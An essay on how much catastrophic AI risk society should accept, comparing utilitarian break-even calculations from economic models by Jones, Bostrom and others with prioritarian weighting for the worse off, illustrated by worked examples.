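# Priority to the Worst Off and Acceptable Levels of Catastrophic AI Risk

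## What is being traded, and how much risk do standard calculations accept?

Acceptable risk is the highest probability of a given harm at which an activity may go ahead, all its effects considered. Regulators have long set such levels for dams, aircraft and chemical plants. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses the same problem, but the potential benefits and harms are larger. Systems that outperform people at most intellectual work could greatly speed up economic growth and medical research. Many AI researchers also think such systems could cause a catastrophe, an event that kills or ruins very many people at once, and that it could be as extreme as human extinction.

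How much of that risk society should accept depends partly on facts, such as how likely the disaster is and how large the benefits would be, and partly on how to weigh benefits and losses that fall on different people. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter test for the basic institutions of a society: social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Either principle could raise or lower the acceptable level of AI risk, because poor and sick people may have the most to gain from the technology and may also face a danger they did not choose. Most published calculations use neither principle and add up gains and losses across people. They are a natural starting point because we can see the effect of priority only by comparing it with a result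 that leaves it out.

### The break-even point

Economists and philosophers calculate how much risk is acceptable by scoring the possible outcomes. A person's well-being is how good their whole life is for them. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's well-being into one score, so that a planner can rank outcomes and policies. The simplest rule adds up everyone's well-being. When the outcome is uncertain, a policy's expected value is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. According to utilitarianism, the best policy is the one with the greatest expected sum of well-being, regardless of who receives it.

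Suppose a government must decide whether to let a powerful AI system go ahead. With probability 1 − p things go well, and social welfare ends up higher by an amount G than it would have been without the system. With probability p things go badly, and social welfare ends up lower by an amount L. The expected change is

(1 − p)G − pL.

Going ahead has positive expected value as long as the first term is larger than the second. The two terms balance at

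p* = G / (G + L),

which is the break-even risk. If the possible gain and the possible loss are equally large, p* is one half. If the loss is nine times the gain, p* is 10%. Doubling both changes nothing, so a dispute about the break-even risk is really a dispute about the ratio of G to L.

A risk below the break-even level can still be unacceptable. The formula compares going ahead with only one alternative, which in much of the literature is never going ahead. If the break-even risk is 10%, a gamble at 5% beats abstaining forever, but it may still be a bad choice if two more years of safety work would reduce the risk to 1%. The formula also adds up gains and losses across people, so it gives the same answer whether those who would bear the loss are the ones who would have enjoyed the gain or different people, and whether or not anyone asked them.

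The size of L depends heavily on the kind of disaster. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They distinguish this from an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential, as extinction would. A nuclear war could easily be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, because if a few billion people survive, they can rebuild and have children. How much worse extinction would be depends on whether people who would otherwise have been born count. Several of the best-known AI calculations avoid this question by including only each person's chance of dying. On that measure, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of the population.

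### Growth against extinction

Much of the economic work on this subject starts from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024). Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption per person (the goods and services a person uses in a year) by 10% for each year that society leaves it running. Each year also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant for ever if people survive. The planner maximises the expected sum of utility, the economist's measure of how much good a person gets from consumption. Everyone consumes the same amount, and death counts as zero utility.

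The planner weighs one more year of running the AI against the danger of that year. The extra year brings growth at rate g and a probability δ of losing everything. Jones therefore needs the value of a year of life, written v(c), in units of a year's consumption. American regulators act as if a 40-year-old's remaining life were worth about $10 million. Over 40 years that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. The optimal rule is to run the AI until growth has made people so rich that

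v(c) = g / δ.

With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should keep going until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

How much richer people must become before that happens depends on the shape of the utility curve. Economists commonly describe the shape with one parameter, γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A higher γ means that the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster as people get richer. The first row of Jones's table of results uses γ = 1, which is logarithmic (log) utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life at consumption c is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the probability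 of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so a utilitarian planner with log utility would accept a 33% chance of human extinction in exchange for living standards about 55 times higher.

With γ = 2, utility becomes 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level. The planner therefore stops running the AI after four and a half years, having accepted a total extinction risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

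The reason is that utility has a ceiling. Under the γ = 2 formula, a person gets 6 units of utility a year today and can never get more than 7, even with infinite consumption. Greater wealth can therefore add at most one unit, while extinction removes six, so the break-even risk is 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. The true figure is lower because a world without advanced AI would also grow and gain part of that extra unit anyway. In Jones's fuller model, with ordinary growth of 2% a year, the break-even risk for an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately is 7.1%, half the simple figure. Log utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

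The one-in-three figure is also sensitive to the assumed annual danger. If the danger is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is less than the six years' consumption that a year of life is already worth. The planner should then never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones calls both danger levels "completely made up", so they can illustrate the trade-off but can't be the basis for a safety standard.

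Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, relaxed some of the simplifications. In Jones's first model the economy grows only while the AI runs, which makes the gamble look better than it otherwise would. When Houlden let the economy grow at 2% a year without AI, the optimal running time fell from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the planner no longer switched the AI on. Houlden also examined a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raised welfare only when utility was weakly curved and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger reduction. The gains were at most 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses were about 0.4%.

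*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a wider range of assumptions. A planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth under an AI that has taken over economic decisions, with some probability that the takeover immediately kills everyone. If the AI delivers 30% growth and welfare is discounted at 3% a year, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% under log utility. The maximum falls to 0.28% with a utility curvature of 1.5 (the running text misprints this as 0.0028%) and to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

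That last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's result for the same curvature, because the two models scale the value of life differently. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption, in line with what regulators use. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where consumption only just keeps a person alive, and express today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their published thresholds fit a multiple of about 47,000. With a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, far more than people's actual choices support. Jones's few per cent is therefore the better guide to what moderately curved utility implies, although the two models agree on the direction.

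The results of these models also depend heavily on discounting. Growiec and Prettner asked when their planner would accept extinction that is certain but delayed. With a curvature of 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner accepts it if it comes at least about 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, the minimum delay falls to 42 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth of welfare today, so the planner will give up the distant future for relatively small gains in the near term.

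### Longer lives

An AI that could make people several times richer could probably also cure diseases. Jones includes this health benefit in a second model, where society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

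With γ = 2, discounted welfare without AI is 325 in the model's units. Fast growth alone raises it to 341.7, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Fast growth with halved mortality raises it to 458, and the break-even risk becomes 29%. Most of the increase comes from lower mortality. Halving mortality with no change in consumption would make the future worth a third more, which gives a break-even risk of 1 − 1/(4/3), or 25%. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both concern how long people live, and extra years of life are not subject to the ceiling on what consumption can provide.

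Jones's break-even risks for the one-off decision are as follows.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a curvature of 2 or 3, a risk of that size is too high if AI brings only fast growth, but well within the acceptable range if AI also halves mortality. On these assumptions, the case for taking the risk depends much more on lower mortality than on higher income.

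Part of the medical gain comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows when fewer people die, and the sum of well-being rises with each additional person. In a variant with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve it. A lower discount rate strengthens this effect. For an AI that delivers infinite consumption, with γ = 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves.

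In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life and leaves out consumption almost entirely. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who will exist whatever we choose, so failing to create someone harms nobody. He compares the decision to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Some 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

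The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching raises expected years of life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

and so whenever the probability of universal death is below about 97%. In the terms of the break-even formula, the gain is 1,360 years and the loss only 40. The result depends on the size of the medical gain. If success added just 20 years, the gain would be 20 and the loss still 40, and the break-even risk would be 33%.

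Bostrom's comparison shows only that, on its stated assumptions, average life expectancy rises as long as the risk is below 97%. Bostrom does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. The comparison leaves out discounting, attitudes to risk, the option of waiting and the distribution of gains, some of which Bostrom adds in later models. Even with those additions, Bostrom writes, the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

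At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year, the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. Diminishing returns to extra years of life have less effect. With the mild curvature that Bostrom takes from health economics, and no discounting, the break-even risk is still about 93%.

If launch can be delayed, the question becomes when to launch rather than whether. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the danger by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another month of research saves more expected years of life than are lost to that month's ordinary deaths. If the initial danger is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula, without discounting, is to wait about nine years and launch when the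 danger is down to 32%. A planner who cared about later generations would have reason to wait much longer, because extinction would deprive everyone who might have come later of a life, while delay harms people now alive.

Bostrom and Jones both acknowledge that their models treat a chance of extinction the same as the death of an equal share of the population. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. The model would therefore give the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Few people would find that plan tolerable. Jones writes at the end of the growth paper that many people feel a 10% chance of extinction should count differently from the death of 10% of the population, and that giving weight to that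 feeling could lead to more conservative limits.

### Paying to lower the risk

In the growth and longevity models, society can only accept the risk or reject it. But a government can also spend money to reduce the risk, so even a risk below the break-even point may be unacceptable if the government could have reduced it cheaply.

Jones later took up this question using the same way of valuing life. If an average American's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much society should spend depends on the size of the risk, the value of life, and how much the spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the coming decade, half of which could in principle be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is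 then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the optimal share is 8.3%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

These figures put no value on future generations, and they rest on guesses about how well safety spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with uncertain quantities drawn at random from wide ranges. The optimal share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. There is very little evidence on how much spending reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes this the central unknown, in a model where safety knowledge builds up over time and competes for the same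 computing power that advances AI capabilities.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for roads and pollution. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five people in nine, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

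They then estimate that a package of measures against all three dangers, including AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. If the package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, it saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate in the official guidance, reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

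The weakest part of the argument is the figure of a tenth of a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a conservative minimum but cannot measure. They think half a percentage point is more likely. Their argument is also narrower than those of Jones and Bostrom. It supports spending on protection until an extra dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit, but it does not determine whether a government should allow the AI system at all. Still, it needs no contested premise about future generations, and it shows that governments' standard methods already justify far more spending on protection than governments have undertaken.

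### Diminishing utility and priority

Nearly all the economic models assume that extra income does less for people who have more, so these calculations may seem to favour the poor already. In Jones's model, this assumption also makes poorer people willing to accept more risk. With γ = 2 and an annual risk of 2%, a person with average American consumption should refuse to run the AI at all. A person with half that consumption values a year of life at only two and a half years' consumption, and by the same rule would gain from running it for several years. Jones observes in general terms that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards.

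However, the formula does not work well at low incomes. Jones fitted it to the average American, and with γ = 2 it gives negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. Taken literally, it implies that billions of people would be better off dead. In that form, it is unsuitable for estimating what the world's worst-off people stand to gain or lose.

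Averages can also hide people who would lose even if AI goes well. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that cannot buy the assets that capture the gains from AI, such as founders' stakes and shares in private companies. If such a household is risk-averse enough, the risk of losing its income to automation outweighs its expected gain, and it would rationally veto a development that benefits the average person. Access to those assets would insure the household and remove its reason to veto.

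All of this follows from diminishing marginal utility, the fact that an extra dollar produces less well-being for a rich person than for a poor one. Priority to the worst off is a further idea about gains in well-being itself, after the effect of income on well-being has been taken into account. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a hundred-dollar bill. The bill normally does more good for a poor person, so a utilitarian already has a reason to give it to them. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash and urgently needs a taxi, so that the bill would benefit both equally. A utilitarian is now indifferent, while a prioritarian still gives the bill to the poor person, because that person's life is going worse overall. Similarly, an extra year of life may do more good for someone who would otherwise die young than for someone who would not, and the first person may also have a stronger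 claim to a year that would benefit both equally.

How quickly the benefit of income tails off is largely a factual question, which economists study by looking at the risks people take and the wages they demand for dangerous work. This evidence can't establish how much a unit of well-being should count when it goes to someone badly off. Raising γ from 1 to 2 in Jones's model cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%, but the planner is still just as utilitarian and has only changed an estimate of how much wealth benefits people.

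The numerical models include diminishing marginal utility but give no priority to the worse off. In Jones's growth model, everyone has the same consumption and faces the same danger, so the planner's sum is one person's expected utility multiplied by the population, and population size cancels out. Bostrom argues in prose that priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch, but the published thresholds do not include it. Growiec and Prettner come closest to including something like it. Their general social welfare function has a parameter for inequality aversion, with a Rawlsian rule based only on the least well-off person as its limiting case, but they do not use that parameter when they calculate how much risk to tolerate. Even at full strength, it would apply to people's consumption, which leaves out anyone whose life goes badly for reasons other than money.

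## How does extra weight for the worse off change the acceptable risk?

Adding priority to the break-even calculation changes one step in it. Instead of adding up well-being directly, a prioritarian planner first puts each person's well-being through a function g and then adds up the results. If N people have well-being levels w₁ to w_N, the score is

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N).

The function g must be strictly increasing, so that making anyone better off always raises the score. It must also be strictly concave, so that an extra unit of well-being adds less to the score when it goes to someone who already has more. The square root has both properties. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 1 adds one point to the score, but the next point takes 3 units of well-being (from 1 to 4) and the one after that takes 5 (from 4 to 9).

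When the outcome is uncertain, the planner ranks policies by the expected value of W. This is ex post prioritarianism, which applies g to how well each person's life turns out. The ex ante form applies g to each person's prospects instead. The break-even formula G/(G + L) still holds, but G and L are now changes in W.

Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, favour a family of functions that the economist Anthony Atkinson used to measure inequality:

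g(w) = w^(1−η) / (1 − η),

with log w taking its place when η = 1. The priority parameter η sets the strength of the priority. (Adler and Treich write it as γ, the letter Jones uses for risk aversion, which is a different thing.) A small benefit to one person counts K^η times as much as the same benefit to someone K times better off. At η = 0 the rule is utilitarian. At η = ½ it ranks outcomes exactly as the square root does, so a small benefit counts twice as much as it would for someone four times better off. As η grows without limit, the rule approaches absolute priority for the worst off, which is close to Rawls's position.

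### Why give priority at all?

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995), a 1991 lecture that drew many philosophers to the subject, starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian chooses the suburb, because the total there is 34, compared with 30 in the city. Nagel thought that helping the disabled child was more urgent even though the benefit was smaller, but he allowed that other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

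The units in this case measure well-being itself, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits a person as much as a rise from 99 to 100. One possible explanation of the disabled child's stronger claim is that inequality between the children is bad in itself. Parfit calls people who believe this telic egalitarians. The other explanation is prioritarianism, which he calls the Priority View.

Parfit's main reason for taking the Priority View seriously is the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it is removed. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people, but it would help nobody. A telic egalitarian can say that this would be terrible on balance, but must also say that it would be good in one respect. Many people find that impossible to believe. Parfit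 thought the objection had great force but was not decisive, and some egalitarians, such as Larry Temkin, accept the implication.

The objection matters in practice because catastrophes can reduce inequality. Suppose a disaster lowers rich people's well-being from 81 to 9 and poor people's from 25 to 4. The gap between them shrinks from 56 to 5. A telic egalitarian has to count the smaller gap in the disaster's favour, even if the losses far outweigh it. A prioritarian counts nothing in its favour, because it makes everyone worse off.

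This difference arises because prioritarians care about how well off a person is in absolute terms. Parfit compares badly-off people to climbers at high altitude, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much even if nobody were lower down. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, adds that the view is simpler than most egalitarian ones, since its supporters need not decide which patterns of inequality are worse.

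Economists reach the same formula from a principle about transfers. According to the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that none is lost, the two do not swap places and nobody else is affected. Adler and Treich defend it in terms of competing claims: both people have the same amount at stake, but the worse-off person has the stronger claim. Utilitarians reject the principle because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. They do accept four other conditions: a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement, it does not matter which person is at which level, people unaffected by a choice can be ignored, and tiny changes in well-being never cause jumps in the ranking. Anyone who accepts these conditions and the Pigou–Dalton principle must rank outcomes by a sum of g(w), with g increasing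 and concave.

The economist Partha Dasgupta called giving extra weight to the worse off ad hoc. Utilitarians argue that suffering and happiness matter equally whoever experiences them, which Parfit found plausible but false. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe a middle position held by the philosopher Roger Crisp, who gives priority only to people below some threshold of well-being and sees no reason to favour the merely rich over the super-rich. They also report that a review of surveys and experiments did not find broad public support for the Pigou–Dalton principle. Lack of public support would make a risk limit that depended on the principle harder for a government to defend, though it does not show that the principle is wrong.

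### Who gains and who loses

Imagine a society of two equally large groups, the poor with a well-being of 25 and the rich with a well-being of 81. A new AI system will either succeed and add 19 to the well-being of one group, or cause a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative, and most are perfect squares to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose first that the catastrophe hits everyone and leaves the poor at 16 and the rich at 64. Total well-being falls by 9 + 17 = 26. The utilitarian break-even risk is 19/(19 + 26), or 42%, whichever group gets the gain.

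A prioritarian who adds square roots starts from a score of √25 + √81 = 5 + 9 = 14. The catastrophe reduces the score to 4 + 8 = 12, a loss of 2. If success benefits the rich, they rise from 81 to 100 and the score rises by 1, so the break-even risk is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If success benefits the poor, they rise from 25 to 44 and the score rises by about 1.63, so the break-even risk is 1.63/3.63, or 45%.

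The weight on each unit of well-being explains both results. When someone moves between levels a and b, the square root changes by (b − a)/(√a + √b), so the average unit has a weight of 1/(√a + √b). A unit gained by the rich has a weight of 1/19, and a unit gained by the poor about 1/11.6. The catastrophe destroys 26 units and removes 2 points, so the average unit lost has a weight of 1/13. Priority raises the break-even risk when the average unit gained has more weight than the average unit lost, and lowers it when it has less. A unit gained by the poor has only slightly more weight than the average unit lost, because the poor are also among those the catastrophe harms.

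The effect is larger if the catastrophe spares one of the groups. Suppose the poor bear all the risk and the rich would get all the gain. The poor could lose 9 units, falling from 25 to 16, and the rich could gain 19, rising from 81 to 100, so the utilitarian break-even risk is 19/28, or 68%. With square-root priority, the loss and the gain each count as 1, and the break-even risk drops to 50%. If instead the rich could lose 17 units and the poor could gain 19, the utilitarian break-even risk is 19/36, or 53%, and priority raises it to 1.63/2.63, or 62%.

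The utilitarian will therefore tolerate a higher risk when it falls on the poor, because the poor have 9 units to lose and the rich have 17. Giving priority to the worse off reverses that order. Adler and Norheim describe a similar pattern in research on fatal risks, where a utilitarian planner prefers to protect people with higher incomes, and a strong enough priority for the worse off cancels or reverses that preference. These figures leave out consent and compensation, which could matter a great deal when one group puts another's lives at risk.

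Priority also lowers the acceptable risk when the same people gain and lose. If the rich bear all the risk and get all the gain, the break-even risk falls from 53% to 50%. If the poor do, it falls from 68% to 62%. This is because a concave g always gives more weight to units of well-being below a person's starting level than to units above it. Everyone is alike in Jones's growth model, so there too ex post priority could only make the planner more cautious. Priority can justify more risk than utilitarianism only if the gains occur, on the whole, at lower levels of well-being than the losses.

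### How far people fall

Suppose the shared catastrophe is much worse and leaves the poor at 4 and the rich at 9. Total well-being falls by 21 + 72 = 93, and the utilitarian break-even risk is 19/112, or 17%. The prioritarian score falls from 14 to 2 + 3 = 5, a loss of 9. The prioritarian break-even risk is 1/10, or 10%, if the rich would get the whole benefit of success, and 1.63/10.63, or 15%, if the poor would. Priority to the worse off therefore lowers the acceptable risk in both cases.

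Most of the well-being that this catastrophe destroys belongs to the rich, but their losses still matter to a prioritarian because the rich end up far below where the poor are today. The last units they lose carry a great deal of weight. Averaged over the whole fall, each unit they lose has a weight of 1/12, nearly as much as a unit gained by the poor. The units that the poor lose have an average weight of 1/7.

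If a catastrophe cut everyone's well-being by the same proportion, a prioritarian using the square root of well-being would become more cautious than a utilitarian once the cut exceeded about 71%, even if all the gains went to the poor. But well-being here is measured over a whole life, so a disaster does not reduce everyone to the same level. Someone who dies at 80 after a good life loses little of it, while a child who dies in the same event may have had one of the worst lives in the society. Adler and Norheim report that prioritarians give more weight than utilitarians to protecting the young from fatal risks.

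Giving priority to the worse off can raise the acceptable risk even when the catastrophe would be very deep. Suppose the poor start at 4 instead of 25, success raises them to 23, and the catastrophe leaves them at 1 and the rich at 9. The utilitarian break-even risk is 19/94, or 20%. Priority raises it to 29%, because the poor start so badly off that they have little to lose and each unit they gain counts for a lot.

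The effect of depth also depends on defining priority by absolute levels. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak instead proposes weighting people by their rank in the distribution, so that relatively worse-off people's interests count for more whatever their absolute level. In Buchak's worked example, the best-off group's weight is the square of its share of the population. If the population is split into two equal groups, the better-off group gets a weight of one quarter and the worse-off group gets three quarters.

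Buchak's article compares outcomes that are certain, but its scores can be averaged over the two outcomes of a gamble. In the original example with the deep catastrophe, the poor's gain of 19 has a weighted value of 14.25, while the losses of 21 and 72 have a weighted total of 33.75. The break-even risk is 14.25/48, or 30%, well above the utilitarian 17%. Each group's weight stays the same because the rich remain better off than the poor throughout. People who agree on giving priority to the worse off can therefore disagree about whether a deep catastrophe calls for more or less caution than a utilitarian would show.

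### The strength of priority and the zero point

The square root is only one choice of g, and stronger priority changes the results by more than a few percentage points. Here are the break-even risks for the original two groups at four values of η.

| Who gains | Who the catastrophe hits | η = 0 (utilitarian) | η = ½ (square root) | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Both groups | 42% | 33% | 24% | 8% |
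| Poor | Both groups | 42% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Rich | Poor only | 68% | 50% | 32% | 9% |
| Poor | Rich only | 53% | 62% | 71% | 84% |
| Rich | Both groups, deeply | 17% | 10% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Poor | Both groups, deeply | 17% | 15% | 12% | 5% |

When the poor gain and the milder catastrophe hits both groups, moderate priority to the worse off raises the acceptable risk, but strong priority lowers it. The stronger the priority, the more the planner cares about the very lowest levels of well-being, and in this gamble the catastrophe takes the poor to the lowest level.

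Parfit gave no figure for the right amount of priority. Large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and Parfit thought we have to judge how large they must be. Adler and Treich suggest using thought experiments to choose η. One is to consider what equal level of well-being would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. Atkinson called this level the equally distributed equivalent. The two groups have an average well-being of 53. Their equivalent is 49 with square-root priority, 45 with η = 1, and about 38 with η = 2. Someone who would not give up 15 units of average well-being to achieve equality should use an η below 2.

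Other cases may lead the same person to choose a different weight. In the 2012 article, Parfit imagines that we can either raise Tom, who is very badly off, from 10 to 20 or raise Ted from 80 to 91. Most people who are drawn to priority would help Tom, and the square root gives the worse off enough weight to support that choice. But it gives them too little weight to favor the city in Nagel's case of the two children, where the suburb scores 8 and the city only 7.6. On Parfit's numbers, a parent who follows an Atkinson function would choose the city only if η is above about 1.9.

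A parameter that high sharply limits the acceptable risk when the stakes are large. If η is above 1, the function has a ceiling, much like the utility curves in Jones's model. With η = 2 and the milder shared catastrophe, even an infinite gain for the rich would not justify a risk above 32%. Parfit warned that such numbers are misleadingly precise, so Nagel's case can hardly establish a parameter of 1.9. But it does show that a judgement about two children can commit someone to a strict limit on gambles with a whole society, and anyone who finds that limit absurd has a reason to reconsider the judgement.

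A further difficulty is that the prioritarian result depends on where the analyst sets zero well-being. Adding the same constant to everyone's well-being doesn't affect how a utilitarian compares policies for a fixed population, but it can change the comparison for a prioritarian using an Atkinson function, because the weights depend on the ratio of one person's well-being to another's. Suppose an analyst puts zero 15 units higher, so that the poor are at 10 and the rich at 66, with every gain and loss the same size as before. For the milder shared catastrophe, the utilitarian break-even risk is still 42%. The square-root figure falls from 33% to 25% if the rich gain, and from 45% to 40% if the poor gain. In the second case, priority for the poor now lowers the acceptable risk instead of raising it, even though no one is better or worse off than before. If the analyst instead puts zero 100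 units lower than in the original example, the two figures become 39% and 44%, close to the utilitarian result.

Atkinson functions also don't work if anyone's well-being is negative. An analyst could not use Jones's utility figures, which can be negative at low incomes, without first moving the zero point. Adler and Treich's arguments suggest placing zero at or below the worst life possible in any outcome, though they note that this choice is disputable. For AI risk, the worst lives would probably include those of children who die early in a catastrophe. A zero that low makes the well-being of poor and rich adults more similar in proportional terms, so a given η gives less priority to the poor, and the analyst therefore has to choose the zero and η together.

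The weight on an extra unit of well-being grows without limit as well-being approaches zero. If η is 1 or more, a catastrophe that took even one person to zero would outweigh any finite gain, so the acceptable risk would be nil. Adler and Treich connect this to the "dismal theorem" in climate economics, in which a small chance of ruin can dominate the calculation because consumption becomes infinitely valuable as it runs out. Utilitarians can avoid the problem by choosing a utility function whose slope stays finite, but the prioritarian weight still becomes infinite at zero. A different family of functions, −e^(−βw), doesn't need a zero point, but changing the unit of well-being can then change the ranking of policies. Adler and Treich prefer Atkinson's family for this reason.

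Even after a planner has chosen g, the effect of priority depends on the facts, as research on climate policy shows. If future generations will be richer than we are, a prioritarian gives less weight than a utilitarian to the damage that carbon emissions will do to them. Adler and Treich show that priority then lowers the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from an extra unit of emissions, and weakens the case for cutting emissions. Adler and Norheim note that this becomes more complicated if a climate catastrophe might leave future people worse off than people today. With AI too, priority can make a planner more or less willing to accept the risk, depending on who gains, who loses and how far the losers fall.

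## Should priority go to people with poor prospects or to people whose lives turn out badly?

When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, each person has a prospect now and will later have a life that goes well or badly. Priority to the worse off could apply to either. The break-even risks of 33% and 45% for the society of rich and poor came from the ex post version, which applies g within each possible outcome and then averages. The ex ante version averages first and applies g to each person's expected well-being. If E stands for a probability-weighted average, the two scores are

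ex post: E[g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)]

ex ante: g(E[w₁]) + g(E[w₂]) + … + g(E[w_N]).

The ex ante and ex post scores are identical when the outcome is certain, but under risk they can lead to opposite decisions, even for one person. Suppose someone's well-being is 25, and a gamble would raise it to 35 or lower it to 16 with equal chances. The gamble slightly improves the person's prospects, because their expected well-being becomes 25.5. An ex ante planner who uses square roots compares √25.5 with √25 and accepts the gamble. An ex post planner averages √35 and √16, gets 4.96, and refuses because this is less than √25, which is 5.

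If a million people face this gamble, it improves each person's prospects, but the ex post planner still refuses it. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone higher expected well-being. Gustafsson (2021) points out in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that every strictly concave g, not just the square root, has this effect when the possible gain is only slightly larger than the equally likely loss.

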